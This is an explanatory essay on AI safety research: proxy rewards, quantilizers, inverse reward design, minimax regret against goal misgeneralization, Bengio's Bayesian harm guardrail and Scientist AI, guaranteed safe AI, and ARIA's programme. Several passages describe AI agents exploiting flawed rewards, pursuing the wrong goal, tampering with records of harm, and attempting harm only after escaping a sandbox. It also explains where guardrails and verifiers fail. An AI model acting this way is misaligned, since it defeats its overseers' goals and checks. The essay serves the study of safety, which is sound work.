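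One of their examples is an agent that controls two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to one of them turning, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. A proxy can agree with them about three of the four settings and give the crash a value of 1. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and one error is still enough. In general, if no state has the perfect value of 1, a finite world has a catastrophic proxy as soon as training tolerates a single wrong state. If people regard 1,000 settings as perfect, the proxy must be wrong about at least 1,001, because otherwise the agent might settle in one of the perfect ones. (This second result assumes that people's values take at least three levels.)

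The result for continuous worlds is worse. For every continuous value function that ranges from 0 to 1, a catastrophic proxy exists, no matter how small the tolerated error or how rarely training lets the proxy exceed it. The proof constructs this proxy by adding a very thin spike to the true function at the worst state. A powerful enough optimiser will find the spike, even though random checks will almost never hit it.

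Cross and colleagues concede that such a proxy is "not particularly natural" and that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist. Estimating how likely catastrophic ones are would require a prior over the proxies that training produces. A prior that favours simple functions is an obvious candidate, but like AIXI's prior, it depends on the choice of programming language.

A rough calculation suggests that a less contrived error would do less harm. Suppose training makes one mistake, which is to value a random setting of the switches above all the others. The agent chooses that setting, and because the setting is random, the expected result is the average over all settings. This is much better than a certain crash, but about as good as setting the switches at random. A single undirected mistake can therefore leave a strong optimiser with something like orthogonal value.

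An even more natural error is to reward a means as if it were an end, which Van Roy (2025) illustrates in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes. Suppose an agent has to wait 48 steps on average before it can move to a halfway point, where each step costs it 1. From there it can move on to a goal worth 100 and then start again. A full cycle takes about 50 steps and yields 99, or nearly 2 per step. To encourage progress, the designers replace the cost at the halfway point with a reward of 5 per step. Under this proxy reward, completing the cycle earns 2.1 per step, while standing still at the halfway point earns 5. The agent therefore stands still and brings its designers −1 per step, the worst average possible. Van Roy recounts a similar case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on people's choices between short clips of play stalled at the top of a ladder that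 it had to climb to reach a key.

Cross and colleagues show that an agent can value every attribute that people value and still trade them off badly. The agent will reach a state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, but of all such states, it may be the one people like least. In a restaurant, an agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might sacrifice all the satisfaction for more meals. How bad this is depends on what is feasible and how much the owner values each attribute. Suppose meals m and satisfaction s can take any nonnegative values with m² + s² ≤ 1. If the owner values m + s, the best attainable total is about 1.41, and maximizing meals alone still gives 1. If the owner values m + 10s, maximizing meals alone reduces the total from about 10 to 1.

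### Choosing at random among good plans

All these failures come from maximising a flawed proxy too hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that an agent with limited optimising power can beat the baseline even if its proxy contains very little information. Such an agent maximises the proxy but is penalised for moving away from a harmless starting policy. The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, and does not help designers find them.

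A quantilizer has a more definite guarantee. Jessica Taylor, Kosoy's opponent in the argument over regret bounds, proposed the idea, and *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced it. Its example is an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. The designers start with a distribution D over plans they trust, such as those human traders would make. The quantilizer ranks these plans by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and draws a plan at random from those. At q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the plans they might make.

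The proof of the guarantee takes one line. Discarding the rest of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by at most 1/q, so for any cost c that is never negative,

expected cost = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · (expected cost under D),

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses plan a. Nobody has to know what c is. If one human plan in a million would crash the market, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses such a plan with probability at most one in 10,000. If crashing the market also happens to be the most profitable plan, a maximiser chooses it every time.

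Among agents that can offer this guarantee, the quantilizer also has the highest expected proxy score. A bound that holds for every cost function must hold for one that assigns a cost of 1 to a single plan and 0 to all the others, so no plan may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. The quantilizer gets the highest average score within those limits by raising the probability of the highest-scoring plan to its limit, then the next highest, until the probabilities sum to 1. It therefore combines the two standards, with a worst-case guarantee over all possible costs and the highest expected value that the guarantee permits.

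The same argument makes the spikes in Cross and colleagues' proof much less dangerous. Suppose tests show that, for all but one in 10,000 plans drawn from D, the proxy is within 0.05 of the true value. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then picks a plan with a larger error at most 1% of the time. The rest of the time, the plan's proxy score is in the top 1%, and its true value is at most 0.05 below that score. Cross and colleagues themselves suggest using quantilizers. But the tests have to use the distribution that the quantilizer draws from, and D itself has to be safe. If one human plan in 50 would do serious harm, the bound on the probability of serious harm at q = 0.01 is 2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

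A quantilizer's usefulness is also limited. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds a cure at most once in ten million attempts. If q is low enough to make a cure likely, the guarantee no longer rules out harms that D causes more than once in a billion plans. The agent also has to choose a single plan for the whole task. If it instead makes ten decisions in a row and applies q = 0.1 to each one, the bound on harm rises by a factor of ten each time, or a factor of ten billion in total. According to a reply in a comment thread on Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is still an open problem.

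### Treating the stated goal as evidence

A quantilizer accepts the proxy as given and limits how strongly it optimizes it. Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about the proxy itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. She doesn't think of lava, which the robot later encounters.

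The robot assumes that Alice chose a reward function that works well in the places she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training).

The number β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. There was no lava in training, so her choice is explained equally well whether the true reward for lava is strongly negative, zero or positive. By Bayes' rule, the robot learns a good deal about dirt and grass from her reward function but remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

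The robot must then act on this uncertainty. Suppose the direct route crosses three squares of lava, a detour scores −4, and the robot assigns equal probability to each square of lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. On average the lava is worth 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible true rewards and choose the route whose worst score over the sample is highest. The direct route could score −30, so the robot takes the detour.

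The robot needs maximin here only because its beliefs about lava are symmetric. Alice probably believes that strange terrain is more often harmful than wonderful. If she had included that belief in the prior, an ordinary Bayesian robot would also have taken the detour, so by her own beliefs, the worst-case rule makes up for an omission in the prior.

In tests on small simulated maps, with lava on 5% of the squares, robots that treated the proxy as uncertain ran into lava less often than robots that optimized it as written. This was true even when the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers for each square. The task became much harder for both kinds of robot when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

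The method also needs a reference point, because adding the same amount to every route's score under one possible reward can change which case is worst, though it makes no difference to an expected-reward maximiser. If the designers set the score of one option to 0 under every possible reward, that option acts as a baseline, and the robot chooses another only if it is better under all of them. Setting the starting position to 0 therefore makes an uncertain robot stay where it is. In the experiments, using the robot's typical behaviour in training as the reference point worked best, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary from case to case.

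None of this is a proof. The worst case covers only the rewards that the robot samples, and 100 samples have a 37% chance of missing a reward that has a probability of 1%. The prior must also include something close to the true reward, which is the realizability assumption again, applied to goals. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that would be valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would rather have the robot use its uncertainty to decide what to ask Alice.

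### Training on the cases where the agent falls short

Sometimes the designers state the goal correctly but the agent learns a different one, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The mouse that ran to the corner of the maze instead of the cheese is an example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training permits goal misgeneralization and that minimax regret rules it out.

Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in one training maze in 1,000, and scores run from 0 to 1. Always running to the corner lowers the average training score by at most 0.001, so a training process that stops within 0.001 of the best average may produce a mouse that does this. If the cheese is outside the corner in 90% of the mazes the mouse meets later, and ignoring it lowers the score in those mazes by 0.8, the mouse's average score there will be 0.72 lower than it could have been.

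Now suppose training stops within 0.001 of the smallest possible maximum regret. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy can be best in every maze, and the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. The trained mouse's regret is therefore at most 0.001 in any maze, and at most 0.001 on average over any mixture of mazes. If the mouse saw only part of the maze, some regret might be unavoidable, and the bound would then be looser.

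Maximin gives no such protection. If the mouse cannot reach the cheese in one of the mazes, every policy has the same worst case, so running to the corner satisfies maximin as well as any other policy does.

In practice, the designers train an adversary alongside the agent. The adversary looks for mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved, and the agent trains on those. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can increase this shortfall by moving the cheese away from the corner. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' grid-world experiments, standard training on randomly drawn mazes produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. Agents trained against an adversary did so less often, and the more advanced adversarial methods did better than the simpler ones. None of the methods found a minimax-regret policy in every case, so the theorem's guarantee did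 not fully apply to the trained agents.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a further weakness of adversarial training. Once the agent's regret is within the bound everywhere, the adversary picks only cases where the regret cannot fall further. For instance, if the mouse has to guess which of two closed doors hides the cheese, training cannot remove its regret, and the adversary may keep choosing that maze even though the mouse could still improve in others.

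The theorem assumes that the reward is correct in the rare mazes and that the designers can train the agent there, although they need not know in advance which mazes those are or what wrong goal to expect. If the reward is wrong in rare cases, an adversary could make matters worse, because it looks for cases where the agent could earn more of the stated reward, including cases where the only way to do so is to exploit the mistake. Minimax regret therefore protects designers who can recognise success, but it offers no protection against a reward that misstates the goal in rare cases.

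### An AI that may be friend or foe

Designers can also leave the agent's goal unknown and restrict what it can do. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider an AI that decides which patients to treat. Treatment is worth +1 if it helps the patient and −1 if it harms them, and no treatment is worth 0. The AI may share the designer's goal or pursue the exact opposite. The designer fixes the share of patients the AI must treat, which is easy to audit, and limits how informative the AI's data about each patient can be.

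In Fudenberg and Liang's example, the treatment helps four patients in nine. If the AI has unrestricted data and must treat four-ninths of the patients, a friendly AI picks exactly those who benefit, and a hostile one picks only patients whom the treatment harms. Fudenberg and Liang prove that with unrestricted data, every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case, whatever share of patients the designer requires the AI to treat.

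Restricting the data can improve the trade-off. Suppose the designer provides only data that lead the AI to give every patient at least a one-in-three chance of benefiting, though some patients may be certain to benefit. The AI treats one patient in six. A hostile AI can no longer pick patients it knows won't benefit, while a friendly AI can still find those who are certain to.

| Design | Friendly AI | Hostile AI | AI that picks patients at random |
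|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrestricted data, treat 4/9 | +0.444 | −0.444 | −0.049 |
| Restricted data, treat 1/6 | +0.167 | −0.056 | −0.019 |

A designer who gives a weight of 5/8 to the worst case and 3/8 to the best scores the unrestricted design at −1/9 and the restricted one at +1/36, so the restricted design is better than treating nobody and the unrestricted one is worse. In a group where treatment usually helps, the restriction is reversed, so the AI may be given data that identify patients who are sure to be harmed, but not data that identify those who are sure to benefit. A designer who has several groups and grows more cautious should withdraw the AI first from those where the right decision is already fairly clear. For example, the AI can add little in a group where only one patient in ten benefits, because treating nobody is already nearly right.

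The weights can be read as beliefs. A designer who assigns a 5% chance to the worst case and 95% to the best expects 0.4 from the unrestricted design and about 0.16 from the restricted one, and so should leave the data unrestricted. Fudenberg and Liang's worst case assumes bad intent and also that the unknown facts about the patients are as unfavourable as possible.

The last column of the table adds a case outside their model, in which the AI's choices are unrelated to who benefits. This is closer to the orthogonal value that Marklund and colleagues prefer as a benchmark. With unrestricted data, the loss in this case is a ninth of what a hostile AI would cause. If the designer gives the 5/8 weight to this case instead of the hostile one, the unrestricted design becomes the better choice, scoring +0.136 against +0.051 for the restricted one. So whether to restrict the data depends on whether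 the designer fears an AI that opposes the goal or one that is indifferent to it. But an indifferent AI does not necessarily choose at random. One that secretly minimises costs might treat the patients who are cheapest to treat, and if the treatment harms those patients, the results are the same as a hostile AI's.

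## What do proofs and run-time bounds on harm add?

An auditor can check how many patients an AI treats without knowing the AI's goals. Some researchers hope to go further and prove that an AI's actions are safe before they take effect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a system with three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The AI can remain a black box because the verifier has to approve its outputs.

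Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a highly capable system. They use bridges as a comparison. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

### Grades of model, specification and proof

The paper grades the many ways to build each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are separate, so level 3 on one does not correspond to level 3 on another.

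| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, read by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties | Tests with randomised details |
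| 4 | Models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
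| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. How hard that is depends on the task. When an AI translates a program from one language to another, the specification requires that both versions behave identically and that the new one has none of a list of security flaws. The world model only has to describe the program's possible inputs and what an attacker can do. For an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the world model has to relate molecular structure to disease, which is much harder. A household robot needs a model of homes and the people in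 them.

### A proof about which worlds?

The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows the world model to be a single model, a probability distribution over models or a set of models. This choice can determine whether an action meets the specification. Suppose the specification for the two-button panel is that the probability of the agent pressing the bad button must be at most 1%, and the agent proposes to press A.

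| World model | Chance that A is the bad button | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A is good | 0 | Allowed |
| A is good with probability 0.995 | 0.5% | Allowed |
| A is good with a probability between 0.98 and 0.995 | Up to 2% | Blocked |
| Either button may be good, with no probabilities | Up to 100% | Blocked |

A verifier could correctly prove all four verdicts. The guarantee is relative to the designers' prior in the second row, a worst case over a credal set in the third, and a worst case over both environments in the fourth. The proof establishes what follows from the designers' assumptions, but the designers still have to choose between averaging over possible worlds and guarding against the worst of them. Like any limit on failures, the specification does not rank the actions that satisfy it.

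At level 5 of the world-model scale, the guarantee must hold in every possible world. This is feasible for a rule such as "this program returns a sorted list", which concerns only inputs and outputs, but impossible for "this advice harms nobody", because any advice does harm in some possible world.

People are the hardest thing to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person, a method they trace partly to infra-Bayesianism, and having the verifier check the AI against all of these behaviours. The result then depends heavily on how wide the set is. If it includes someone who would use any useful information to cause harm, an AI that answers questions fails the check.

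### A guardrail built on the most worrying plausible theory

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, co-authored the proposal and has also worked on a verifier for cases where nobody has a single trusted world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea using a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. All the theories fit the data, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. The majority may overrule that member in a vote, but the committee can't underestimate the true risk if it acts on the highest risk that any member predicts.

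Real theories differ in plausibility, so the guardrail keeps a probability for each one and updates it by Bayes' rule. When an agent proposes an action, the guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm under that theory, and selects the theory with the largest product. It blocks the action if the chance of harm under that theory exceeds a threshold C.

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of harm | Product |
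|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The average chance of harm is about 7%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action when C is 10%. The cautious guardrail selects theory 3, under which the chance of harm is 60%, and blocks the action.

The first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that there are at most countably many theories, all distinct, and that the true theory has positive prior weight. After enough observations, the chance of harm under the selected theory is always at least the true chance. This is because the true theory becomes the most probable, so any other theory with a larger product of probability and predicted chance of harm must predict a higher chance of harm.

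The theorem does not specify how much data the guardrail needs, and with too little data the guardrail can fail badly. Suppose the true theory has probability 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.6, for a product of 0.06. Suppose also that a false theory has probability 0.8 and predicts harm with probability 0.08, for a product of 0.064. The guardrail selects the false theory because its product is larger, and allows an action with a 60% risk of harm.

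An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations are usually not independent, and the evidence may never identify the true theory. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the weaker fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability assigned to the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight w. They compare the inverse of that assigned probability to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a stock has at most a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold.

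For this case the guardrail keeps a shortlist. It ranks the theories by current probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. In the table, theory 3 has 10% of the total, so it stays on the list at α = 0.05 and drops off at α = 0.15. The second theorem states that if

α < δ · w,

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest chance of harm on the shortlist is at least the true chance at every step. If w is 2⁻²⁰ and δ is 0.01, α has to be below about 10⁻⁸. The pessimistic agent that plans for its worst plausible world needed a similar figure.

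### The price in harmless actions

Neither theorem limits how often the guardrail blocks harmless actions, and a guardrail that blocked everything would satisfy both. With α at 10⁻⁸, a theory with a one-in-ten-million probability can be enough to block an action. More data may not help, because some simple theories fit any amount of data and still imply that a harmless action is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues list this first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

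The test of the guardrails uses a simulated slot machine with ten levers. A known list of ten bits describes each lever, and a hidden list of ten bits determines the rewards. A lever's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and each pull adds random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, set at about the average reward of a typical best lever, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the agent gets up to 25 pulls. The agent prefers levers with high rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion. It starts by giving all 1,024 possible hidden lists the same probability.

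Over 10,000 episodes per setting, a guardrail given the hidden list prevented nearly all explosions when C was small enough. At C = 0.1 even that guardrail allowed many, because a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of an explosion. To keep the risk over 25 pulls below 5%, C has to be about 0.002. The shortlist guardrail rejected almost everything when α was close to 0, which led to few explosions and little reward. It rejected almost nothing when α was close to 1. At intermediate values it performed much like a guardrail that used the average over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The first theorem assumes independent data, which this experiment did not have. Its guardrail was about as restrictive as the shortlist guardrail with a low α.

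The test favored averaging because the experimenters drew the hidden lists from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. Taking the worst case over plausible theories should help more when the prior is poor, but the experiment did not examine that. When the shortlist cut-off α was large, the guardrail still overestimated the risk of most pulls, even though the theorem gives no guarantee here once α exceeds 1/1,024. But it usually underestimated the risk of levers with a true risk of 50%, so its good overall record came from the less dangerous levers.

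Both theorems also assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is among those considered. Suppose an action does harm half the time, but the only two theories considered put the chance at 40% and 60%. After 400 trials, ordinary chance variation can make the evidence favour either theory by more than 3,000 to 1, and which one it favours will keep changing forever. Whenever the evidence strongly favours the 40% theory, the first guardrail underestimates the risk.

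The agent might also interfere with the record of harm. Under one theory, the guardrail's data show whether harm occurred, and under another, they show only whether somebody recorded it. The two theories fit the data equally well until the recording first fails, after which the evidence favours the second. If α is small enough, both theories are very likely to stay on the shortlist until then. The guardrail can therefore block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

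### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed building such a guardrail from an AI with no goals, called Scientist AI. In June 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025) reported that Bengio had launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. Its central component, a predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. The training data distinguish facts from claims, so a sentence from a web page becomes "this author wrote that...", and the predictor has to infer whether the claim itself is true. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers.

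In the safety argument of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the system first estimates the odds of a specified harm if it releases an answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds by α or more, where α is a limit on added risk. At α = 0.5, it blocks an answer that would double a one-in-a-million risk but allows one that would raise a 10% risk to 15%.

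This rule uses the predictor's average over theories, whereas the 2024 guardrail used the most worrying plausible one. The 2024 theorems bound the true chance of harm, but Bengio and colleagues now promise safety only relative to the beliefs an ideal Bayesian would hold given the same prior and data. The new theorem doesn't cover hazards that those beliefs miss. Small risks can also accumulate across answers. Twenty answers that each add 0.4 to the log-odds could together raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 0.3%, so the designers need a separate limit for the whole deployment.

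The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that systematically hides harm. The bound is C_bad × R_shell, where R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar accuracy, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. If R_shell were 10⁻¹² and C_bad were a million, the probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate either number in practice, so the argument depends on reasons to think they are small.

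One of those reasons is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot could seriously damage the mental health of 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 of its messages to each of them. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, all 10,000 would occur with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this figure only for illustration. The theorem does not assume independence, and the errors could easily share a cause. If one predictor in a million treated all gently worded manipulation as harmless, R_shell would be at least about one in a million.

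By late 2026, Scientist AI was still mostly a design. The July 2026 paper specifies requirements for the process that separates facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm for it. That month, LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing power from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models.

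### Can anyone write the model and the specification?

The most basic objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and 100,000 steps, this bound is about 90%. But the designers have to estimate ε from data or judgement, as they would for any other safety argument, because the proof cannot supply it.

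They also reply that an AI can carry out an elaborate, dangerous plan only if the relevant events can be predicted accurately, in which case an accurate world model is possible too. This shows at most that such a model could exist inside the AI. The verifier needs a model that people can trust and that covers every way the AI might do harm, while the AI only has to predict how its own plan will unfold. Their third reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, since regulators and outsiders can then dispute particular assumptions.

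Specifying harm is at least as difficult. A measurable proxy for harm can fail like any other proxy, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI can help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications differ. They also recommend specifying safety for a whole system. For a self-driving car, "do not hit anything" is easier to formalise than "recognise every pedestrian". The Scientist AI paper leaves the choice of harmful event to the designers, and concedes that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

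A proof can also create false confidence if people forget that it concerns a model. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the AI while it runs and handing over to a simple backup system when events contradict the model. This helps if the first such event is harmless. It helps less against an agent that searches for profitable plans among those the verifier allows, since a plan may be profitable precisely because the model omits its harm.

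### What cheaper proofs can reach

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this agenda through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. In early 2024 the plan was to demonstrate that frontier AI could deliver economic value in business- and safety-critical domains, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*. One part of the programme was to build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, and another was to do the machine learning. In late 2025 ARIA turned away from the machine-learning part and expanded the work on tools.

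ARIA (2025) explained that the programme needed results sooner because AI was likely to change society sooner than the agency had expected, and that feedback comes faster in information technology. It also cited an American defence research programme that had shown a decade earlier that formal verification can make software meaningfully secure. ARIA hopes to use AI to do this faster and more cheaply for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Dalrymple has since handed the programme to Nora Ammann. In 2026, ARIA wrote on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the core mission was unchanged and that the first applications were likely to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Engineers in these fields can often state exactly what a system should do, so the programme has moved towards the problems where world models and specifications are easiest to write.

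Proof itself now takes far less effort. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) recounts how volunteer mathematicians took a day in November 2026 to certify a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could read a proof that long, so it would not reach level 10 on the verifier scale. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough for formal proofs because people only have to trust the program that checks them, which can be a few hundred lines long.

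However, the Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state and concerns only numbers, so the mathematicians needed no model of the world and easily agreed on what to prove. When proofs take little work to produce, people can verify much larger software, such as operating systems and the sandboxes that confine AI models. But the proofs don't show whether a model of human behaviour is accurate or whether a definition of harm is right.

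A proof could still help a lot with the sandbox. Testing the sandbox and the AI separately can't establish their combined risk, because the AI might attempt harm only when it has found a way out. If a proof rules out software flaws and leaves a one-in-10,000 chance of a hardware fault or human error, the chance of a harmful escape is at most one in 10,000, whatever the AI's goals. The engineers still have to estimate the chance of a hardware fault or human error without a proof.
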